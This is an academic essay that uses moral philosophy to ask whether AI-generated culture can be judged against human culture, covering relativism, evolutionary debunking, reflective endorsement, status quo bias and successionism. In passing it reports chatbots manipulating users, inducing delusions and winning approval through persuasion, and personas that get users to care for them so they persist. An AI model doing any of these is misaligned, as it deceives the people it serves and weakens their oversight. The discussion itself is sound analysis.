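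Anthropologists found the stronger position hard to keep, and *Cultural Relativism 2.0* calls relativism's status among professional anthropologists equivocal. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says Melville Herskovits, another of Boas's students, wrote the 1947 text. He had left some room for opposing governments that conquered weaker peoples, and the anthropologist Julian Steward objected in 1948 that this breached the whole principle. In a 1999 declaration, the association accepted a duty to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the chance to realise their humanity. The declaration equates that humanity with people's "capacity for culture". By this standard, an AI-generated culture that left people nothing to make or pass on would deserve protest even if they enjoyed it.

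*The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels, 1999), the best-known philosophical criticism of cultural relativism, opens with a story about the Persian king Darius. He found that Greeks were horrified at the thought of eating their dead fathers, while the Callatians, who did eat them, were horrified at the thought of burning them. Relativists infer from such differences that morality contains no objective truth. Rachels replies that this doesn't follow, since people can disagree about the shape of the earth even though there is a fact about it. The relativists' conclusion might still be true, as Oxford University Press notes in a summary of his argument, so Rachels also tries to show that it has unacceptable consequences.

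If relativism were true, we couldn't call another society's customs inferior, even if that society advocated slaughtering peaceful protesters. *James Rachels*, a University of Maryland course outline, gives this example. We could also find out whether an action was right just by consulting our own society's code, and we couldn't call a change in that code progress. The Chinese campaigners against foot-binding would have been wrong until most people agreed with them, and then right. Similarly, an AI-generated culture would become good once it had taught its standards to enough people, so Sahoo's memetic capture would be a way for a culture to justify itself, which is hard to believe.

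Rachels also argues that cultures share more values than they seem to. If people refuse to eat cows because they think a cow may contain the soul of a grandmother, they share our objection to eating grandmothers but hold a different belief about cows. He adds that every society has to care for its young, expect some honesty and restrict killing, because it couldn't survive otherwise. This is reassuring about unfamiliar human cultures, but less so about a culture that AIs form among themselves. AI agents that exchange information need some honesty, but they have no infants to raise, and a program with a backup loses less by being switched off. They might still value caring for the young and restricting killing because they learned from our writing, but their survival wouldn't require it.

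### Real and notional confrontations

In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the popular form of relativism contradicts itself. It holds that "right" only means "right for a given society", and concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. That conclusion is a rule for every society, which the premise rules out.

He still thought relativism contained some truth, and tried to isolate it in "The Truth in Relativism" (1974–75). Two outlooks are in real confrontation for a group if each is a real option for its members, meaning they already hold it or could go over to it. To go over to an outlook, they must be able to live by it without losing their hold on reality, for instance through widespread self-deception, and to accept the change in light of whatever rational comparison is possible. If they know about an outlook but couldn't go over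 to it, the confrontation is notional.

Williams's examples of outlooks that are no longer real options include the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. Calling the samurai's code noble or barbaric has little substance because we can't adopt or reject the code in any way that affects how we live. Williams confined this point to matters such as ethics. Phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, is still false even though nobody today could seriously adopt it. *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* describes his position as an attempt to reconcile relativism with a weak form of cognitivism, the view that moral claims can be true or false.

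People today face a real confrontation with AI-generated culture made for human audiences, because they can adopt it and many already are. Some bad ways of adopting it fail Williams's conditions. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that spies are following him is losing his hold on reality, and a society that slips into memetic capture never compares the new culture with its old one.

A mature AI-to-AI culture seems more like the samurai's. People might be unable to keep up with it or understand it, so they couldn't live by its values. But unlike samurai culture, which can no longer affect us, it would exist alongside people who still have some say in whether it develops. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams, notes that he later made explicit that his relativism applies only across history, not between cultures that exist at the same time. His relativism therefore gives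 us no reason to withhold judgement about a culture that people are now helping to build.

### Moral realism and the origin of values

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, one culture may really be better than another, but realism alone doesn't identify the better one. If suffering is bad in itself, for example, an AI-generated culture with less suffering might be better than ours.

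In the 80,000 Hours interview with David Duvenaud, the host, Rob Wiblin, raised the possibility that if something is valuable regardless of what people believe, machines might pursue it after people had lost power, and the result could be good even though no human had endorsed it. Duvenaud thinks that moral facts depend on what is in our heads. But he said that even a moral realist should ask whether AI successors would care about the true morality, and he expects that by default they would care about growth. If we somehow care about the true morality today, he argued, we need to preserve that concern.

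The philosopher Sharon Street explains why a realist should find even that "if" troubling. "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, nearly everyone thinks they have a reason to look after their children, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Street then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

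If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Realists may answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, which is that parents who felt bound to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not any independent truth required them to do it. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, not that nothing matters.

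Street isn't committing the genetic fallacy, because when we test a basic value we have to use other values, which have similar origins. Chemists, by contrast, could test Kekulé's idea about benzene without relying on the dream that suggested it.

Her argument also applies to machines. A language model's values come from human writing, raters' approval, company rules and commercial success. These influences would have produced the same values whether or not they were true. If a model condemns cruelty because the people who wrote its training data did, any doubt about how those people came to that view also applies to the model. Raters may also have rewarded it for sounding agreeable. Developers can choose a model's values deliberately, which natural selection can't do, but they rely on their own values to choose. Someone who dismisses a machine's ethics because they came from training should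 therefore be equally suspicious of their own upbringing.

The moral realist David Enoch replied in 2010 that selection could have steered us towards moral truth without tracking it. If survival is at least somewhat good, creatures that evolved to value survival will often be right. This argument might favour human values over machine values, since commercial competition selects models for something other than human survival, but a defender of AI culture could reply that the spread of AI systems is good and that systems which value it are right too. Both sides would then be assuming part of what they want to prove, namely that the thing their values were selected for is good.

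### Judges who know both cultures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for comparing pleasures of different kinds. If almost everyone who has experienced both prefers one, regardless of any duty to prefer it, that one is more desirable. A fool or a pig may disagree, but only because they don't know the other side of the question. We could compare two cultures in the same way, by asking people who had lived in both which was better.

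A few people have lived in two cultures and chosen between them. In a 1753 letter, Benjamin Franklin claimed that when white colonists were captured young by Native Americans and later ransomed by their friends, they soon tired of colonial life and escaped back to the woods. He said that Native American children raised among colonists also left for good once they had visited their relatives. If he was right, people who knew both cultures generally preferred the Native American ones. However, Franklin was generalising freely, and captives who had married and made friends may have gone back for those people rather than for the culture.

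Adults alive now could judge AI-generated culture made for people, since they remember life before it. But they formed their tastes on human culture, and once they have died there may be nobody who knows both. No human knows AI-to-AI culture from the inside. AI systems have been trained on a great deal of writing about human culture, but none has grown up in it, so they too may know only their own culture from the inside.

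Mill's test is also hard to apply to people whose preferences change. He argued that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have lost the capacity to enjoy the higher kind. By that reasoning, a woman who abandons novels for AI-generated serials is no longer a competent judge. But a defender of the serials could dismiss anyone who returned to novels as acting out of habit. We would need to check separately whether the woman could still follow and enjoy a long novel. If she could, her preference would be evidence in favor of the serials. If not, she might prefer them because they had made her unfit to judge.

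### Whether a new culture can earn respect

In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor suggested that if an unfamiliar culture has shaped the life of a whole society for a considerable time, we should presume that all human beings can learn something important from it. We then have to study the culture, and may find much in it to reject. Taylor thought it would be condescending to give a favourable verdict on demand, without studying the culture.

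Taylor's account also suggests a way out of the circle. He expected serious study of another culture to change the student's standards, so that the final judgement would draw on both cultures. This works best when neither culture can overwhelm the other. A highly persuasive AI culture might change its students' standards a great deal but change very little in response.

No AI-generated culture has earned the presumption yet. Taylor excludes even short phases of major cultures, and it isn't clear how to count time for machines. At one round of copying a month, AI systems would complete a hundred rounds in just over eight years, while a hundred human generations take about 2,500 years. But old cultures impressed Taylor because large numbers of people with different characters had used them to make sense of their lives. A hundred rounds of copying among similar models wouldn't show that. AI-generated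 culture for human audiences could show it over several generations. This would be much harder for AI-to-AI culture, unless the systems had lives to make sense of and people could learn something from the result.

Long survival is hard to fake, but a practice can last because of power or, as with foot-binding, because no family wants to risk being the only one to stop. Taylor could answer that his presumption applies to whole cultures, not to each of their customs. Even so, the survival of an AI-generated culture would be better evidence of its worth if people were free to leave it.

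### Approval after reflection

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you, who made no errors of reasoning, would want you to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

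A culture shaped Lonnie's craving, but facts about his body corrected it. Information could also correct many views about AI culture. Someone who loves an AI companion might feel differently on learning that its owner had designed it to discourage her from seeing friends. Someone might also despise AI poems less after learning that he had enjoyed several without knowing an AI wrote them.

According to *A Humanistic Discipline*, Williams agreed that someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. But he thought that correcting people's false beliefs and bad reasoning would still leave them free to choose their ends. He discussed Owen Wingrave, an opera character whose proud military family presses him to become a soldier. Owen hates military life, and he could know everything about the army without wanting to join it. If Williams is right, well-informed people from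 a human culture and an AI culture could reflect without making any mistakes and still disagree.

Nobody can be fully informed about both cultures, either. Connie Rosati and David Sobel, two critics of accounts like Railton's, argued in the 1990s that one person may be unable to appreciate several very different lives. Part of knowing what it is like to live entirely within one tradition is not knowing the alternatives.

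Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky recognized that an extrapolated wish could end up far from anything people today would accept, and he called this gap "distance". He distinguished conclusions that people would readily accept on hearing them from conclusions that they would need a long education to appreciate.

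The result depends on who takes part. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from living humans, which seems unfair if AI systems are moral patients. But if every copy of a program counted separately, 80 billion copies would outnumber 8 billion people ten to one. The phrase "grown up further together" also leaves open which culture people would grow up in. If they grew up in conversation with AI systems, they might come to approve of AI culture for that reason alone.

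Duvenaud suggests a simpler test. In a good future, he says, AI systems might run most things, but if they asked people whether they agreed with how things were going, people would say yes on reflection. But the systems would also have influenced the people they asked. Sharma and colleagues found that users already rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than usual. The problem resembles Duvenaud's own example of a turkey, for which each meal is equally good evidence that the farmer cares for it and that he is fattening it for slaughter.

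People's approval of a culture is useful evidence that it is good only if they probably wouldn't approve of a bad one. Suppose we think an AI culture is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and that a good one has a 90 per cent chance of winning their approval.

| Chance that a bad culture would also win approval | Chance that a culture is good, given that people approve of it |
|---|---|
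| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

If people would approve of a good culture 90 per cent of the time and a persuasive bad one 80 per cent of the time, their approval raises the chance that the culture is good only from 50 to 53 per cent. Their disapproval would be more informative, lowering the chance to 33 per cent, because they would disapprove of the bad culture twice as often as the good one.

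A better procedure would try to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of persuasion. For example, 500 people could learn about an AI culture from its own AI guides, and another 500 could learn the same facts from human critics. If 62 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second approved of the culture, their judgments would seem to depend mostly on the facts. If the figures were 80 and 30 per cent, they would seem to depend mostly on who taught them. The human critics aren't neutral either, but a verdict that both groups reach is harder to produce by persuasion alone.

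Even the wording of a question can change the answer. Duvenaud says his first reaction to some other race running the Earth in a thousand years is that he may not mind. When he asks himself on what day his descendants would be killed or replaced, he finds that he does mind. Both descriptions could fit the same future, so whoever chooses the description has some control over what people endorse.

### Why change looks like progress

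People who would welcome an AI successor often argue that it would be a mistake to fix our values forever, just as it would have been a disaster if our ancestors of a thousand years ago had fixed theirs. Duvenaud calls this a moral optical illusion. If we measure moral progress by closeness to our own values, history will seem to have improved steadily up to the present. But if values keep changing, the future will move away from ours, so we should expect it to look increasingly wrong.

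We can represent each period's values very crudely as a point on a line, with 0 for a thousand years ago, 5 for five hundred years ago, 10 for today and 15 for five hundred years from now. Each number in the table is the gap between a period's values and the judge's.

| Judge | 1,000 years ago | 500 years ago | Today | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone 500 years ago | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
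| Someone today | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone in 500 years | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

All three judges see history improving up to their own time. Only the two earlier judges can look at a later period, and both see decline.

Culture can appear to have improved over time even if values changed at random. If values took one step left or right at random in each generation, they would typically have been about 5 steps away from today's values 25 generations ago, and about 10 steps away 100 generations ago. Someone judging the past by today's values would see a rough improvement, even though values had only drifted. So if people in 2300 approve of their AI-generated culture and pity us for having lived without it, that will be weak evidence that it is better, because they would probably say much the same if it were worse.

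Wiblin objected that this depends on there being no moral facts. If people in the year 1000 had fixed their views on natural science forever, they would have gone on making mistakes, and morality might be similar. That is a fair reply, but science has tests that don't depend on the scientist's values, such as whether an eclipse happens when astronomers predict it. Moral realists would need to show in some comparable way that moral views have been getting closer to the truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that moral progress so far doesn't give us grounds to expect people to converge on what is truly good.

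Progress can still happen despite the illusion. Enslaved people objected to slavery while it was legal, and some Chinese parents hated binding their daughters' feet even as they did it. We don't need modern values to see the end of these practices as an improvement, because people at the time had reasons to want it. Similarly, a later generation's approval of AI-generated culture would be more persuasive if they could explain what they had gained in terms that we would accept now if we knew the facts.

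If our descendants' approval of AI culture is weak evidence that it is good, so is our approval of human culture, since most of us grew up in some version of it and would probably have approved of another if we had grown up there. Duvenaud concludes that we should want to lock in our values, at least in a broad and abstract form. But if each age approves of its own values whatever they are, our approval of ours doesn't show that they are worth locking in. We might still want to protect them because they are ours, but that attachment isn't evidence that they are better.

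Human cultures have been judged by outsiders as well as by their own members, which is a somewhat better test than a culture's approval of itself. Thousands of peoples have lived by different standards, criticised their neighbours and sometimes borrowed from them. But all these critics were human, and many wanted to conquer or convert the people they criticised.

A culture may teach people to approve of it, but this can be less of a concern when they approve of particular things than when they approve of a whole way of life. Surgical patients had feared the pain of surgery for centuries before ether came into use in the 1840s, so modern culture didn't have to teach them to want an anaesthetic. An AI-generated culture could earn similar credit by giving people something they had wanted before they encountered that culture.

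## Whether preferring human culture is a bias

Someone might prefer human culture without thinking it better than AI-generated culture, just as a parent can keep a child's clumsy drawing on the kitchen wall without thinking it better than a print of a Vermeer. Evidence could show that human culture is not better, but no blind test of poems could refute the claim that humans have reason to favour it anyway, because that claim is about loyalty and attachment.

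People who think human culture is better only because it is theirs are biased in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say whether it is acceptable to favour human culture while admitting that it isn't better. Arguments by G. A. Cohen, Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler suggest that it is, though none of these arguments covers all of human culture.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the socialist political philosopher Cohen argued for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue were made of a material so rare that Michelangelo could carve an even finer *Eve* only by destroying *David*. Anyone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should let him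 do it. On Cohen's view, this treats *David* as a mere container for beauty and overlooks the value of the statue itself, which he calls particular value. A thing can also have personal value, which comes from its relation to someone. For example, a bride may refuse to swap her wedding dress for a more expensive one.

Cohen accepts that a large enough improvement can justify a replacement, though he thinks we should still regret what we lose. Suppose a village's singing tradition is worth 10, and the fact that it already exists adds 3 to the case for keeping it. A replacement worth 12 wouldn't justify the change, but one worth 20 would. Cohen's principle doesn't fix the size of this addition, so two people who accept the principle can still disagree about almost any real case.

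He also holds that justice always outweighs the bias. His argument therefore gives no reason to keep foot-binding, which wronged the girls who suffered it and had little value to conserve. It is less clear whether to keep milder faults. Cohen wrote that he wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. By that reasoning, someone might keep the spite in a tradition of political satire but end a tradition of beating apprentices.

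Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, but he didn't object to all change. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college kept its identity when it installed plumbing and electricity, but would lose it if it built a glass tower in the middle of the main quad. AI tools that help playwrights might be like the plumbing, while AI-written plays that left theatres with no human playwrights would be more like the tower. If a theatre opens an extra stage for machine-written plays and the old one continues as before, nothing valuable is lost, so Cohen's argument doesn't apply.

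The argument may also depend more on a thing's history than on its existence. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and wants to break it up to make an even better statue. This seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. Sass's *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly observes that someone who judges actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) appeals instead to people's attachment to things that are part of their lives and the hurt of losing them.

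If history or attachment is the real reason to keep a culture, Cohen's argument can't justify preferring human culture forever, because AI-generated culture would acquire both. People in 2200 might have grown up with machine-made songs, as their grandparents did. They would have Cohen's reason to keep those songs, even if human composers offered them slightly better ones. His argument gives people alive now a good reason to refuse small improvements that would destroy what they have, but it doesn't give human work special standing.

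### Williams on the human prejudice

Williams offers a reason that does depend on being human. In *The Human Prejudice*, he denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which people could be important or unimportant. Human beings matter to human beings, and this doesn't commit anyone to thinking that they matter more to the universe. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are, because the fact that they are human is reason enough.

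Critics call this preference speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the word dates from the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it as a name for bias towards the interests of one's own species. Singer argues that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist when they argued about whether machines might replace people.

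Preferring human culture could be speciesist only if AI systems had interests that the preference harmed, for instance if people shut down systems that enjoyed composing in order to leave more work for human composers. A reader who throws away a machine-written novel wrongs nobody, because the novel itself has no interests.

Williams replies that the critics' own standards, such as rationality and self-awareness, also matter only because we care about them. He adds that the preference for humans differs in structure from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made up further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans mostly don't offer a further reason. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends him by arguing that for many of us concern for humanity is at least as basic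 as any value we might use to justify it.

Part of Williams's contrast between racism and preferring humans works for animals but may not work for AI. He says that oppressed people come of age when they speak for themselves, whereas other animals will never ask for a justification or understand one. A language model can already produce a request for one in fluent English, though it is unclear whether anything in the model cares about the answer. If something in a model ever does, "because we're human" may no longer be enough to justify the preference.

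Williams ends with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than us. They conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us, or if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He thinks we could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its culture against a group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. Singer disagreed. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but said that if one did, we should side with what is right. Julian Savulescu suggested that self-interest might justify resisting. Grau answers that Williams was asking a different question, whether people could resist without abandoning morality.

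Williams is right that people don't need a cosmic justification to defend their way of life. But *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, raises the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and Williams's argument doesn't provide a way to tell. Most of us think that people may spend more on their own country's schools than on foreign ones, but may not enslave foreigners to pay for them. Loyalty to humanity presumably has similar limits. Williams wanted people to extend their sympathy to other animals.

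Loyalty to human beings is also different from loyalty to the things they make. If a machine-written course taught children to read after human-written courses had failed, someone loyal to humans would choose the machine-written one. Williams's argument supports preferring human culture where it is part of people's identity, as with a language or a religion, but it gives no reason to prefer a human-made advertisement.

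### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where no more babies are born. Nobody dies early in that case, yet Scheffler expects many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would see little point in a project that might take 50 years, and people might also lose the motivation to write history or compose music. He concludes that what we value now depends heavily on strangers living after us, in some ways more than on our own survival.

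This is a conjecture about how people would react, and some would surely carry on. We also know that human life will end eventually and don't seem to mind much. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, which audiences find funny. So his argument seems to work only if the end is close enough to interrupt our projects.

His method can be extended to machines. Suppose that no more babies are born, but AI systems keep running indefinitely, finish our research and perform our music. A mathematician might be nearly satisfied, since an AI would still prove her conjecture. The cancer researcher wouldn't be, because there would be no patients. A woman who teaches prayers so that her community can go on praying wouldn't be satisfied either, because machines reciting the words wouldn't be that community. Scheffler's argument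 therefore gives some people a reason to want human successors, and others a reason to want successors who understand the work, whether or not they are human.

This argument gives less support to human culture if people survive but AI systems make most of what they read and hear. The cancer researcher would still have her patients. A playwright might lose what she most wanted, younger playwrights who would learn from her and react against her. But her need for successors doesn't oblige anyone to become one. Plenty of crafts have died out because young people preferred something else, and few of us think the young people wronged the old craftsmen.

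### Whether AI systems are our descendants

In his 2023 essay "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", quoted in the blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), Robin Hanson calls future human-level AI systems "literally our descendants". If our instincts lead us to fight them because they are strange, he writes, that is "a huge evolutionary mistake". He also argues that the children of earlier generations replaced their parents' values with their own. A devout farmer of 1500 would find his village godless today, yet we don't think the villagers are wronging him. Hanson asks why we should expect our values to be protected when the farmer's were not.

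The blog post replies that Hanson confuses different lines of inheritance. People pass on genes by having children and ideas by teaching, and AI systems would inherit only the ideas. Hanson counts as genes whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, a definition so loose that, according to the post, even the gut bacteria a person excretes would count as descendants. On this view, people who object to being replaced are making no evolutionary mistake, because their genetic line is competing with a cultural one.

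This is a good answer to Hanson's appeal to natural selection, but it doesn't show that we owe our loyalty to genes. Adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry, while a sperm donor may feel nothing for children he has never met. Parental loyalty seems to grow mainly out of years of care on one side and dependence on the other. Cultural descent alone doesn't create that kind of relationship. Every modern mathematician descends intellectually from Euclid, but it would be odd to say that he owed them what a parent owes a child. Someone who had spent years bringing up an AI system might come to love it as a child, but this wouldn't give everyone else a reason to make way for it.

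Hanson's comparison with past generations is harder to answer. The farmer's descendants still had human bodies, fell ill, fell in love and brought up children, so their new values met many of the same needs as his. AI systems may have none of these needs. Hanson doubts that this matters much, because human cultures have already held a very wide range of values. He may be right about the range, but the farmer also brought up his children and could argue with them, as they could with theirs, so each generation had some influence on the next. The comparison fits people who gradually take up machine-made culture because they like it. It fits much less well if machines replace people, since that would be more like conquest than like one generation succeeding another.

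### Carlsmith on otherness

Hanson also suspects that much of the fear of AI is a fear of those who are different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this charge seriously in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), although he also thinks that AI may be extremely dangerous. He writes about Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and treated them as friends, until a bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith still wants people to meet minds unlike their own with gentleness and respect, while remembering that such minds may do terrible things.

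He answers Hanson by distinguishing an objection to difference from an objection to violence. Someone who fears that AI systems will kill people need not dislike them for being different, and would object just as much to human killers. But he also questions his own side. If a slight difference in values would make a very powerful AI system dangerous, then a human with the same power might be dangerous too, because other people's values, once thought through, may also differ from ours.

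The same distinction between unfamiliarity and harm is useful for culture. Many Europeans once dismissed unfamiliar music from other continents as noise, and a listener who rejects machine-made music only because it sounds strange may be making a similar mistake. But a song that encourages lonely teenagers to starve themselves is harmful whoever wrote it.

### The reversal test

People may also prefer human culture because they are used to it. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which people choosing between investments picked an option significantly more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement. The paper also mentions coffee, which some countries banned when it was new.

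In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect this status quo bias. Applied to AI and culture, it has four steps.

1. Choose something that could go up or down, such as the share of the songs, stories and lessons people encounter that machines have made or selected.
2. Ask whether a larger share would make things worse.
3. If so, ask whether a smaller share than today's would make things better.
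4. If a smaller share would also make things worse, explain why today's share happens to be the best one.

Someone who wants to get rid of AI pictures and personalised feeds answers yes at the third step. She may be wrong, but she isn't just attached to the present. Another critic might oppose any increase in machine influence but also refuse to give up machine translation and film recommendations. He apparently believes that the present mix is better than one with more or less machine influence, though nobody planned it and it was different two years ago. If he can't explain why it is better, Bostrom and Ord would say that we have reason to suspect bias. He might avoid that charge by wanting more translation and less ranking, since "machine influence" covers several things and the best amount of each could differ.

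There are also good reasons to keep the culture we have. Some people would lose out in the transition, such as a composer who has spent 20 years learning a trade, though these losses would happen once, while the benefits of a better culture could continue for centuries. Change is also risky, because we know roughly what life was like with less machine influence, but nobody has lived with much more.

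The strongest reason to favor our present culture is that some changes are hard to undo. Suppose that culture is worth 100 and that more machine influence would bring it to either 120 or 60, with equal probability. If we couldn't go back, the expected value would be 90, so we should refuse. But if we could try the change briefly and lose only 5 by returning, we would end up with either 120 or 95, an average of 107.5, and the trial would be worthwhile. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a permanent change and welcome a trial of it. Going back would be possible only if some people still knew how to write songs and teach children without machines, so this argument supports maintaining those skills, but not keeping today's mix of human and machine influence permanently.

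Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, for people who oppose a change because of transition costs. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a therapy can make up for the loss. Years later the chemical disappears, which leaves people more intelligent than they were at the start. If nobody would then want to reverse the gain, it is hard to argue that the original level was best.

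A similar case for culture might involve machines that translate 20 books a year into Icelandic. A fault is about to reduce this to 10, so publishers buy a second system to keep the number at 20. When the fault is repaired, the machines translate 30. Readers who had opposed a rise to 30 might not want to scrap the second system. In that case, their opposition probably came more from being used to 20 than from any harm from machine translation.

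Neither version of the test is a problem for Cohen, because he says that a valuable thing's existence counts in its favour. *Warrants to conserve* (2021), a paper on his argument, tries to avoid relying even on this claim, and argues that certain properties of valuable things directly justify keeping them. On both views, anyone who objects to a change must still identify something valuable that it would destroy, and a vague wish for things to stay as they are isn't enough.

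### Why each side's ideas spread

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit expects that losing power to AI "will probably feel fine" because people will develop a culture that explains why it is moral progress. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he looks for the beginnings of such a culture in successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or inevitable. He mostly asks why the view might spread, rather than whether it is true.

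According to Kulveit, people who build AI systems have usually heard that their work might end in catastrophe, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The idea that AI systems are our children, and should inherit the world, relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes. It draws on respectable ideas, such as the campaign against racism and the belief in progress. Kulveit adds that AI systems may spread gentler versions of this idea themselves, because a chatbot persona that persuades users to care about it is more likely to survive.

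Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. As an example, one reader cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in an AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they have a momentous secret. Another wondered whether he himself found near-certainty of doom comfortable because his own failures would then hardly matter. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about ideas of doom.

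It is just as easy to explain why pro-human ideas would spread whether or not they were true.

| Pressure | How it helps successionist ideas | How it helps pro-human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to be good | Developers can think of themselves as parents of a better species | Critics can think of themselves as defenders of humanity |
| Sadness at becoming obsolete | Being replaced becomes an achievement | Human work keeps something that no machine can have |
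| Money | AI companies gain customers and investors | Artists and publishers protect their incomes |
| What AI systems spread | Personas that ask for care win supporters | Companies train assistants to seem harmless and content to serve |

Pro-human ideas have also long had an advantage, because until recently ideas could spread only through people, and people like to hear that they are special. Parents who want their children to inherit the world have probably passed that wish on to them.

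One commenter warned that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring would discredit almost every belief, unless we allow that people sometimes reason well. Kulveit replied that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and that in subjects as hard as ethics people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. That may be so, but it is a criticism of the reasons for successionism, and we can check it only by examining those reasons. His account of how the idea spreads would be just as plausible if successionism were true.

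These accounts are most useful to people who apply them to themselves. A developer who likes to think of AI systems as her children has reason to recheck her arguments, and so does a novelist who is relieved to hear that no machine will ever write well. But which answer people find more comforting has no bearing on whether AI systems can have lives worth living, or whether readers would lose anything if nobody wrote novels.

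## Whether two whole cultures can be ranked

People might be unable to say whether AI-generated culture was worse than human culture even if they settled every dispute about bias and values, agreed on a list of criteria and trusted the same judges to apply them. Some criteria could favour one culture and others the other, and there might be no common scale for weighing them. It might also be unclear where one culture ends and the other begins, or which human culture to compare.

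### When each culture wins on something

Imagine that the judges score two cultures from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

| Culture | Participation | Knowledge | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| AI-generated | 5 | 7 | 6 |

One culture dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A culture that scored 7, 3 and 6 would be worse than the human one in the table, no matter how much weight knowledge gets. In the extreme outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people neither understand culture nor benefit from it. That culture would score so badly on any criterion that concerns people that nearly every human culture would dominate it.

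In the table, the human culture is 3 points ahead on participation, 3 points behind on knowledge and level on beauty, so the order depends on whether participation or knowledge matters more. With weights of 50 per cent for participation, 20 for knowledge and 30 for beauty, the human culture scores 6.6 and the AI-generated one 5.7. If participation and knowledge swap weights, the AI-generated culture scores 6.3 and the human one 5.4. The weight of beauty doesn't affect the order, because the cultures tie on it.

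The judges can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If they all think participation matters more than knowledge, they will all rank the human culture first, even if some think participation matters slightly more and others ten times as much.

Dominance is rarer when the list of criteria is longer. If each criterion were equally likely to favour either culture, independently of the others, one culture would lead on all three criteria a quarter of the time, but on all ten only once in 512. Dominance is probably more common than this because real criteria tend to go together. Rich and peaceful societies often have better health and schools, and more free time.

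Adding up the scores still involves choosing weights, because the totals depend on how the judges divide the categories. Both cultures total 18, but if the judges split knowledge into science and history, and give each the old knowledge score, the AI-generated culture wins by 25 to 22. It also wins, by 210 to 192, if they multiply the original scores, because multiplication favours a culture without any very low score. Multiplying might be reasonable if people who know little can't make much use of their chances to take part, but that is partly a judgement about value.

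Two things can be comparable even if their ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 book on incommensurability, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines two philosophers who are almost equally talented, except that one is slightly more proficient technically and the other writes slightly more clearly. Their ranking depends on the weight given to each skill, but it would be odd to call them incomparable when they are nearly the same.

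### Without a common scale

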